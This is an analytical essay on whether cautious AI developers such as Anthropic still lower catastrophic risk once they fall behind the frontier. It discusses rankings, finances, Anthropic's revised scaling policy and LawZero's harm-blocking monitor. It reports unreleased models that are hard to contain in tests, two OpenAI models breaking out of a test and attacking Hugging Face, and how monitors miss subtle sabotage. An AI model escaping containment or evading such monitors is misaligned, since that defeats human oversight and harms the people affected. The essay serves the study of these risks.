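# Careful AI developers that stay in business but stop leading: what their survival does for catastrophic risk

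## Staying in business and shaping the most capable systems

A small number of companies train the large AI models that now write software, carry out research and operate computers with little supervision. The leaders include OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude). Some of the people who run these companies think the technology could cause a catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), lists loss of control over AI systems and their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the dangers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" when it prepared to sell shares to the public.

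Amodei describes his company's strategy as a middle way between not building AI and building it recklessly fast. The aim was to build carefully, succeed commercially, and so get AI companies to compete on safety. But a company can build carefully and earn plenty of money, and still have no influence over the most capable systems because somebody else builds them. It is far from obvious that such a company lowers the risk of a catastrophe.

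### Terms

The **frontier** is the set of the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, including those the public cannot use. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was one such system in April 2026. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company gave it only to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity firms because it worried about the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws.

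A company **sets the frontier** when it builds the most capable systems of the time, and so decides how to train, test and release them. OpenAI did this with GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for roughly a year. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A company that wants to keep deciding how the most capable systems are trained, tested and released therefore has to win the lead repeatedly.

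A **careful developer** is a company that accepts real losses of money, speed or customers to lower the risk from its systems. The term describes what a company does, whether or not it is sincere, so it can fit a company one month and not the next. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in its own safety framework. Anthropic, usually the more cautious of the two in public, said the same month that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip". Anthropic may have been right about its own models, but on that occasion OpenAI was the company that gave up speed to lower risk.

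A developer's **safety cost**, which researchers also call the alignment tax, is the money, time or capability it gives up to make a system safer than it would otherwise be. Anthropic's current top models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but organizations must apply for access to Mythos. The safety cost includes any sale Anthropic loses because a customer wanted Mythos and could not get it. It also includes lost time, such as the delay of more than a month in training a new model, which Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus.

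A cautious company can also lose a very large customer. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let its models be used for "any lawful purpose," a phrase that would have covered mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a national security risk. According to Nolan, a district court largely sided with the company in August, a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

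**Lag** is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and another developer reaching it. Epoch AI's scores allow a rough estimate, since each is uncertain by several points. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, 2026, with a score of 157.9. Anthropic's first general release above that level was Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, at 158.3, a lag of twelve weeks. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 on June 16 at 152.7, about seven months after Google passed that level with Gemini 3 Pro in November. These lags cover only models on general sale. Some customers already had Mythos Preview seven weeks before Opus 4.8 came out, so Anthropic's lag in what it could build was probably shorter than twelve weeks.

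### Why survival and influence can come apart

A company stays in business as long as customers, or investors who expect customers, cover its costs. Most buyers want a model that is good enough for the job at a price the job justifies. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) remark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already don't justify paying for Fable 5.2. A developer some way behind the leader can serve those tasks. It may also find a trusted niche among customers, such as regulated firms or governments, who pay more for reliability, security or reputation than for the highest capability. Albergotti (2026) suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race to the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch.

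Influence depends on other people. A company changes the risk from systems it does not build only if someone who builds or regulates those systems acts differently because of it. A competitor might adopt one of its safeguards, or a legislature might write one of its tests into law. Paying customers do not bring this about by themselves. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold over a year that included the federal ban, and the growth did not persuade the government to accept the company's limits on military use. (Anthropic was also at or near the frontier throughout that year, so the episode is awkward for anyone who thinks that leading is enough.)

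Survival and influence are still connected, because training frontier models is very expensive and revenue pays for it. Revenue may also depend on having the better model. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this largely to a period when its models worked less well in practice while OpenAI's Astra was impressive, though he notes claims that seasonal demand played a part. Mowshowitz, a commentator who read the company's share prospectus closely, also reads it as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors. If Anthropic believes this, it does not expect to survive comfortably as a follower. It seems right to discount the claim somewhat, because a company asking investors to fund enormous spending on computing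 has a strong incentive to argue that second place is worthless.

Anthropic's own history, by contrast, is decent evidence that a developer can prosper while a few months behind. Claude Fable 5 took first place on the Epoch index in June 2026, the first Anthropic model to do so since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, as ProPakistani reported. The company therefore went more than a year without the top score. Its revenue still grew from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and Fable 5 was on sale for only the last three weeks of that period. This history is little evidence of how a developer two years behind would do.

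The table lists one company for each combination that has a real example. It sorts companies by position, regardless of how careful they are.

| | Sets the frontier | Does not set the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| **In business** | Anthropic (late 2026) | Z.ai (mid-2026) |
| **Out of business** | No known example | Argo AI (closed in 2022) |

OpenAI shares the top-left cell with Anthropic. Companies that stopped competing at the frontier but stayed in business belong beside Z.ai. Argo AI, which developed self-driving cars, shut down after Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it. The empty cell is empty because a company that has closed trains nothing. Its former staff and published methods may still affect the field, but other companies make the decisions about new systems. The disputed case is a careful developer that moves from the top-left cell to the top-right.

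### The position in early December 2026

Anthropic, the best-known developer with a safety brand, was still among the leaders in November 2026. It released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, the same month that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but that neither met Epoch's standard for its own employees on real work tasks.

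Other rankings order the two differently. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, placed Astra second. Kan and colleagues placed it first on GDPx, their benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields including chip design, biology and finance, but called it bad at software engineering. The same split had appeared with the previous generation. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. It seems more accurate to say that two companies set the frontier together than to name a single leader.

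Anthropic was also in business on a very large scale. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives the main figures from its amended prospectus:

| Anthropic | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | about 144% | about 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
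| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The operating loss came mainly from computing power that Anthropic had bought on expensive short-term contracts, and the company also cited $2 billion in non-cash charges for an employee donation program. The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes whose value had risen. With $146.6 billion in liquidity at the end of September, Anthropic did not appear close to failure.

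Anthropic had promised to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company is counting on much more growth. It could probably survive a period in second place, but it has less room to settle into being a small, careful business than its cash alone would suggest.

Corporate law partly determines whether Anthropic's owners would let it fall behind for the sake of safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust of financially disinterested members can elect a majority of the board, and the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of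 the votes on most other shareholder matters. Outside investors, who could buy shares on the Nasdaq exchange from November 19, therefore cannot make the company move faster just by voting for it. But they can sell their shares, and they might want to if safety measures slow Anthropic's gains in capability relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth. Anthropic has warned that this may happen, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

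For Anthropic, then, the subject is a conditional one: what would follow if caution cost it the lead.

### Models that the rankings omit

All of these rankings leave out the strongest models, because outsiders can't test them. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2, apparently more powerful than Mythos 5, then its top model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff were using both models heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work (tasks the model carries out largely by itself), and that the company had no plans to release Model 2. Anthropic called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year.

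By November the gap seemed to have widened. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that unreleased models at both companies were far more powerful than anything on sale, and difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. These sources are anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. The models' mathematical results are public, however. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results.

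Nobody outside the companies can say how large the gap is. Even Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its assessments of earlier models, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability. A public ranking can therefore mislead, since a developer whose products trail may have the strongest system internally.

Some people at the two companies want to stop releasing frontier models and reserve them for internal use. That would further separate a company's survival from its influence over the most capable systems, since its income would come from the models it sells and its position at the frontier would depend on the ones it keeps. It would not remove the danger either. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills.

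### Three positions

People who accept all of these facts still disagree about what a careful developer is worth once it no longer leads.

- **Influence requires leading.** Whoever builds the most capable systems decides how carefully to train them and when to hold them back, so a careful developer that falls behind loses its hold on the risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supplies the premise when he writes that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, though he adds the societies that govern it.
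- **A developer can shape the field from behind.** Its research, its staff and its example can change what the leaders do, partly through a race to the top, in which one company's visible safety practices push competitors to match them.
- **Neither survival nor leadership is what lowers the risk.** Only a common rule, a limit or standard that binds every frontier developer at once, can do that. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, leans this way: he asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and argues that taking Amodei's writing seriously means no longer entrusting him with so much power.

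## The case that influence requires leading

The belief that a careful developer has to lead is older than Anthropic. OpenAI's 2018 Charter dealt with artificial general intelligence, meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that to address the effects of such systems on society effectively, it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", and that advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough by itself.

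Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which held a similar view. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company argued that many of the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers without such systems would struggle to make progress on them. Anthropic acknowledged that safety-minded research on large models could speed up the arrival of dangerous ones, but worried that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers with systems "far behind the frontier".

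The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without strong ones, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the more careful ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic said in February 2026 that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

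The argument has four premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not any particular careful company builds it.
2. The companies with the most capable models set norms for the rest.
3. Important safety research needs the newest models.
4. If a careful company falls back, less careful companies decide how to train, test and release the most capable systems.

If all four hold, a company that wants to lower catastrophic risk should stay at the frontier and accept some risk from its own systems to do so.

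### How well the premises hold up

The claim that powerful AI is coming whether or not any single company builds it seems right, because several developers are within months of each other and one of them stopping would not stop the technology. But a company that competes hard for the lead may still make dangerous systems arrive sooner.

On norms, Dubach, an outside commentator, summarizes the mechanism: a company at the frontier can publish its safety practices, hire the best alignment researchers and speak to policymakers with credibility. Whether competitors then copy those practices is an empirical matter, and so is how new a model has to be for useful safety research. Anthropic's share prospectus adds a reason to want the newest models that was barely relevant in 2023. As Nolan reports, the company's models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research". A developer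 that falls behind therefore has weaker research assistants as well as less interesting research subjects. (Anthropic also warns that misaligned behavior by those models could undermine the same research, so the advantage comes with a risk of its own.)

The argument depends most on its premise about who takes over, and Anthropic overstates that premise. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace only if every more careful developer paused too. If Anthropic alone had stopped in November 2026, OpenAI would most likely have set the frontier. Three months earlier, OpenAI had slowed a release on safety grounds, while Anthropic saw no need to pause its own models. Anthropic dropping out would then add risk only to the extent that OpenAI is less careful. That difference could be large, but it is much smaller than the difference between Anthropic and the most reckless developer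 imaginable.

OpenAI's Charter complicates the case for leading. OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued that a safety-minded company needs to be at the frontier, and they are each other's closest competitor. Each can sincerely believe that the other would handle the lead less well, so both have a reason to speed up, even though at most one of them is right.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

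The Responsible Scaling Policy shows how Anthropic handled this argument when writing its own rules. The first version, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments: if a model passed a certain level of capability, such as being able to help people create dangerous weapons, Anthropic would need a stricter set of safeguards. It called each set an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3, which Anthropic put into effect for relevant models in May 2025, mainly addresses people with modest resources who want help with chemical or biological weapons.

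Williams and Freund, two researchers at the governance institute GovAI, write in their assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the if-then structure committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The commitment always had an exception, which became broader over time. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version allowed it whenever another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

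Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pause commitment. Much of the policy now depends on what competitors do, which was previously addressed in a footnote. Anthropic separates the plans it expects to carry out regardless of other companies from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

The gap between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it plans for itself is widest for the most capable systems. One threshold covers AI that can dramatically accelerate research, which Anthropic currently defines as a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover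 malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic's own plans are ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behavior, and published reports with outside review. A company could do all of this substantial work and still be unable to make the argument Anthropic recommends.

Delay survives in an appendix about competitors. "Highly capable" here refers to the research threshold just described.

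| Situation | What Anthropic says it will do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs |
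| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table has no row for a close race with a competitor whose safeguards are weak or unknown. That is probably the most common situation and is also the most dangerous. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have the information to tell which situation it is in.

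In the first row, the value of a lead is the time a company can spend on safety without losing its position. Since GPT-4, no model has held the top public score for much more than three months. On that record, the commitment would allow about three months of delay, and probably less, because Anthropic would resume before its lead had disappeared. Unreleased models could make the real lead longer or shorter.

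### How Anthropic and its critics explain the change

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that the company no longer felt unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Kaplan presented the change as a renewed commitment to safety, arguing that the world is no safer if one company pauses while the others race on. Tech Trenches objected that Anthropic had replaced the one line that could have prevented a release with a line that documents it.

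In a post released with the new version, Anthropic (2026) explained in more detail what had gone wrong. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead it found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing the tests did not show that the risk was high, and a large laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available. Governments were also slow to act. And some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to put in place. The research organization RAND has said that security good enough to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

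This account seems persuasive about why a pause might not influence anyone else. It has less bearing on whether Anthropic should build a system whose risks it can't contain, a question the original policy did answer.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 at Anthropic, defends the change more enthusiastically than Kaplan seems to. He thinks the unilateral commitments were a mistake from the start. If Anthropic had found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop, which he thinks would have had little public benefit. This created enormous pressure to find that the model had not crossed the threshold. Karnofsky felt that pressure, but he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under it. He also expects that a company pausing alone in the current political climate would look alarmist and would help its competitors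 raise money and recruit. He thinks the leader of a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, and this argument for leading does not depend on the leader's models being safer.

Karnofsky has an obvious stake in the policy he wrote, but his point about distorted risk assessment is still worth taking seriously because he admitted it about his own workplace when he did not have to.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive. Their main worry was that Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment. But they had already doubted that it would pause, and they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise the company would not follow. They also valued the new Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and which also covers internal models that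 pose significant extra risk, and the new Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals against which the company grades itself.

They made two criticisms that bear directly on the case for leading. The first was that if no company can act alone without losing too much ground, Anthropic's own reasoning implies that it should push harder for regulation, and they thought its efforts lagged. The second was that Anthropic could have promised more that would hardly have set it back in the race, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. Competition explains why Anthropic would not promise to stop, but not why it did not make these smaller commitments.

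### What the share prospectus says about falling behind

Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, eight months after the policy change. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the company says its success depends largely on building better frontier models than anyone else. The company also warns that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. Mowshowitz goes further, reading Anthropic as expecting to lose without recursive self-improvement.

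The filing also describes conditions that could make Anthropic decline quickly. According to Mills, customers can cut their usage relatively quickly, while some of Anthropic's computing contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. Missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others, bring forward debt repayments and put the company's access to computing at risk. So if a weaker model drove customers away, Anthropic might soon be unable to train a better one. According to the newsletter Memorandum, a lab that stops making such computing commitments falls behind, loses customers and talent, and eventually can't do the safety work it prioritizes.

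If this is right, the distinction between survival and leadership matters less than it appears to, because a company this heavily committed could not survive without leading. The argument is probably too pessimistic about a short lag. Anthropic's revenue grew roughly eightfold during a period when it mostly lacked the top-scoring model. Companies also have legal reasons to list every plausible misfortune as a risk factor. But the commitments are much larger now, and a lag of a year or two might well start the decline that the filing describes.

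Anthropic's reasoning is also hard to judge from outside, because leading is now both its safety strategy and its business plan, and nearly every decision to go faster serves both. Outsiders learn more from decisions where the two conflict.

Anthropic's stated terms for slowing down are fairly restrictive. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally, but that other steps to slow frontier development must apply across the industry. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company favored a pause only if several leading labs, in more than one country, agreed to "stop under the same conditions". In practice, Anthropic has shown somewhat more restraint than these terms require. It delayed training a model by more than a month for security reasons, and it had no plans to release Model 2.

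### Whether staying in front wears away caution

The main objection to the case for leading is that a company can use it to justify dropping any precaution that would let a competitor overtake it. Suppose a safety test would take two months and the nearest competitor is six weeks behind. By the argument above, the company should shorten the test, since otherwise a less careful developer will take the lead. The same reasoning applies to every later test. A company that follows it each time keeps its lead but ends up training and releasing models much as its competitors would have, so its lead no longer makes anyone safer.

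The history of the pause commitment fits this pattern well. In two and a half years, the exception for competitors widened from an extreme emergency to a general condition, and then the commitment disappeared. The State of AI also recounts that Coxon, an employee who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, said the work there is sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving.

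The evidence is not all on one side. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It weakened promises about future systems. Anthropic also gave up federal business rather than accept the government's terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which is hard to square with a company that drops every costly principle. (That refusal cost it customers and not the lead, so it is an imperfect test.)

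Defenders of the strategy can also reply that the argument, if applied honestly, limits how many precautions a company can justify dropping. Leading is valuable only to the extent that the company is safer than whoever would replace it. Each precaution it drops makes that difference smaller, which weakens the case for dropping another.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 15% if a rival leads and 5% if the careful company does, and that each is equally likely to lead. Suppose also that each precaution the careful company drops raises its chance of leading by ten percentage points and the risk from its own systems by one. The total risk is the average of the two companies' risks, weighted by each one's chance of leading.

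| Precautions dropped | Chance that the careful company leads | Risk if it leads | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 60% | 6% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 70% | 7% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 80% | 8% | 9.4% |
| 4 | 90% | 9% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 100% | 10% | 10.0% |

A company that cared only about total risk would drop two precautions, or at most three. Its systems would still be about half as dangerous as its rival's. So the argument does not justify dropping every precaution.

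But the company decides where to stop using its own estimates about itself and its competitors. If it wrongly believed that the rival's risk was 30%, each further step would look worthwhile and it would drop all five. It would then be certain to lead, and the total risk would be 10%, the same as at the start. Nobody can measure these quantities well, and a company whose revenue depends on leading has an incentive to overestimate the risk its rivals pose.

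A rival can also respond by cutting corners to catch up. If it did so after the careful company dropped two precautions, each would again have an even chance of leading, but the total risk would be at least 11%, higher than if neither had changed its practices. This seems like the more serious problem, since AI companies watch each other closely and the advantage from dropping a precaution may last only a few months, while the added risk may last much longer.

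### What could stop the slide

Version 3.0 contains one firm limit. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. This prevents the company from weakening those protections, but it doesn't require stronger ones as models become more dangerous, so a company can keep every existing safeguard and still become less careful relative to what its newest systems can do.

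The policy ordinarily lets the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of implementing it, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. But if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds relatively little to the risk that other developers already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the board, must explicitly approve it. Anthropic must also explain how it compared itself with competitors and what it did to seek regulation.

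A check makes sense here, because a company that wants to drop a precaution to stay in the lead will probably need to make that claim. But the check works only if management acknowledges that the claim played a major role. Williams and Freund worried that keeping the old pause commitment with its exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that it was adding little risk even when that was false. That temptation remains under the new rules. Mowshowitz also notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. To him, the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

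Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes a more general test for AI companies: someone must have the authority to pause, the company must have the money to sustain the delay, and managers who bypass a safeguard must face consequences. He suggests that finance chiefs model a 90-day delay before each launch.

Anthropic has enough money to delay a model. Its operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026 were about 12% of its liquidity, so it could survive 90 days with no revenue, and it could keep selling its other models during a delay. Breaking the Trust's terms is less certain to have consequences. Outside shareholders who want to enforce the terms must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year and keep it throughout the lawsuit. The company, the voting trustees and the founders' entity have separate rights to enforce them, but it is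 easy to imagine a dispute in which none of these wants to sue.

None of these checks specifies when the company should prefer to fall behind, which is the limit the argument most needs. Such a limit is hard to write. Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but has very little confidence that anyone can define them well in advance.

OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise is admirable because it commits OpenAI to giving up the lead to the right competitor. But OpenAI decides which projects are value-aligned and how close they are, and in November 2026 it and Anthropic released rival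 flagship models within days of each other.

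## The case that a developer can shape the field from behind

OpenAI's promise to help a rival implies that a company can lose the race and still contribute. People who take this view only have to show that the risk from other developers' systems is lower if a careful developer survives than if it closes, even if following is less useful than leading.

The illustrative figures used earlier give a sense of scale. They put the chance of a catastrophe at 15% if the rival leads, and at 10% overall if each company is equally likely to lead. If the careful company never leads, the risk is 15% minus whatever it achieves from behind. It would have to cut the rival's risk by a third to make up for its lost chance at the lead, which is a lot to ask. But cutting it by a tenth would bring the total down to 13.5%, a large benefit from a company that no longer builds the systems in question. (A company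 can do most of the same things while it leads, so none of this is a reason to give up the lead.)

There are at least six ways in which a developer might have such an effect.

### Publishing methods that make safety cheaper

A careful developer can pay researchers to find a way of making models safer and then publish it. Competitors pay only to implement the method, so safety costs them less. If the cost falls far enough, they use the method and their systems become less dangerous. OpenAI planned for something like this in its 2018 Charter. It committed to getting the whole AI community to adopt safety research, and expected to share more of that research even as it published less of its other work.

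The developer needs money for the research and enough technical credibility that competitors take the results seriously. It also needs models similar enough to the leader's that the results carry over, which is the requirement most at risk when it falls behind. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, which fits Anthropic's argument that some problems appear only in very capable systems. But many problems also appear in less capable ones. A developer some way behind can probably still learn how to stop a model from obeying malicious instructions hidden in a web page, because its own models have the same weakness.

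Publishing safety research can also backfire, because competitors are most likely to adopt the methods that improve their products, and those are also the most likely to speed up their progress. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce the kind of answers people prefer, grew partly out of safety research. It also made chatbots much more useful, and so arguably helped to start the present race.

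### Showing that a precaution is affordable

Companies often object that a new rule would cost too much, and legislators struggle to check this because the companies know their own costs best. The objection is much weaker if one company already takes the precaution and still makes money. Legislators can then require the precaution of everyone, as they did with seat belts, and the leading company has to comply whatever it thinks of the company that adopted it first.

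A careful developer that stays in business is evidence that careful development is commercially viable. To shape the field this way, the developer needs paying customers, costs that outsiders can verify, and a government willing to legislate, but it does not obviously need a model near the frontier.

But falling behind weakens the evidence. If a company spends heavily on safety and then loses the lead, its competitors will blame the spending. The company would have to show that it fell behind for another reason, such as having less computing power, or that the precaution accounts for little of the lag. This is much easier to show for a test that takes a week and 1% of the training budget than for a six-month delay.

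Governments may also act too slowly. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, does not think sufficient regulation will come in time, even though the companies themselves ask for it. He says this in an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026).

### Training people who later work elsewhere

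A careful developer trains its researchers to test models and recognize danger. Some later move to the leading company, a regulator or an outside evaluator, where they may insist on a test nobody else would have thought of. To attract them in the first place, the developer needs to pay competitive salaries and offer interesting work. It can probably do both for some time after losing the lead, although ambitious researchers tend to want to work on the newest models. The researchers also need some authority at their new employer, which the developer cannot arrange.

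Bengio's career is discouraging on this point. He addresses his letter to the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work, some of whom now build the systems he fears. He admits that he long played down the danger, so he was not trying to spread caution when he taught most of them. But he has also concluded that safety staff at the leading companies are not slowing the race enough. He quotes Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic, describing an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among people who just try to make their own work as safe as possible.

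Bengio therefore asks people who truly prioritize safety to leave the frontier companies. If they do, the remaining staff will be less careful on average, and Bengio concedes that people inside have far more information and resources than the public. The advice makes sense only if those who leave can do more good elsewhere, and the alternative he has in mind is his own organization, LawZero.

### Supplying defensive tools: LawZero

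Most ways for an AI system to cause great harm involve getting past somebody's defenses. A developer that does not lead can strengthen those defenses, for example by selling software that finds security flaws before attackers do, or a monitor that checks what another company's model is about to do. The buyers are businesses that run the model or might be harmed by it, so the developer does not need permission from the company that built the model.

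Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025. LawZero presented its approach as a way to make AI both powerful and fundamentally safe, and said that protecting "human joy and endeavour" should guide every frontier system. It intends to build its main project, Scientist AI, without a memory or goals, unlike the AI agents that companies sell to carry out tasks, according to *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026).

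LawZero wants organizations to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for those agents. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would be harmful and blocks it if that probability is above a threshold (SiliconANGLE, *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab*, 2025).

Choosing the threshold is hard because harmful actions are rare. If an agent takes a million actions, ten of them harmful, a monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly blocks one harmless action in a thousand will also block about a thousand harmless actions. A customer who finds this intolerable will raise the threshold, and more harmful actions will get through. Better probability estimates would ease the problem, but they presumably require a monitor that understands what the agent is doing. A fairly weak model can detect an agent deleting a company's backups,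 but it may well miss a subtle flaw that a much stronger model has deliberately put into a long program.

LawZero has grown quickly from 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months. In January 2026 he said his new research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin" (Goldman, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, 2026). The next month Canada's AI minister said LawZero was raising money to expand to more than 200 staff. By July it had a formal safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) for an AI that judges and blocks other models. *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (Digital Journal, 2026) describes the plan. The governments of Canada and Germany have since provided CAN$300 million (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026), and Bengio says he has a plan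 to secure billions more.

In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as something Bengio's colleagues were building, so it is too early to credit LawZero with lowering the risk from any frontier model. LawZero does show that a developer can pay for this kind of work without customers, at least on a modest scale. CAN$300 million is a little over US$200 million, and Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026 were about $190 million a day. If a good monitor has to be nearly as capable as the model it watches, LawZero will need billions.

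A monitor that customers install also doesn't cover the models a leading developer keeps for itself. In July 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (余, 2026, *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*). Hugging Face could have had better defenses, but only OpenAI could have put a monitor on the test.

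### Keeping the means to return: Safe Superintelligence

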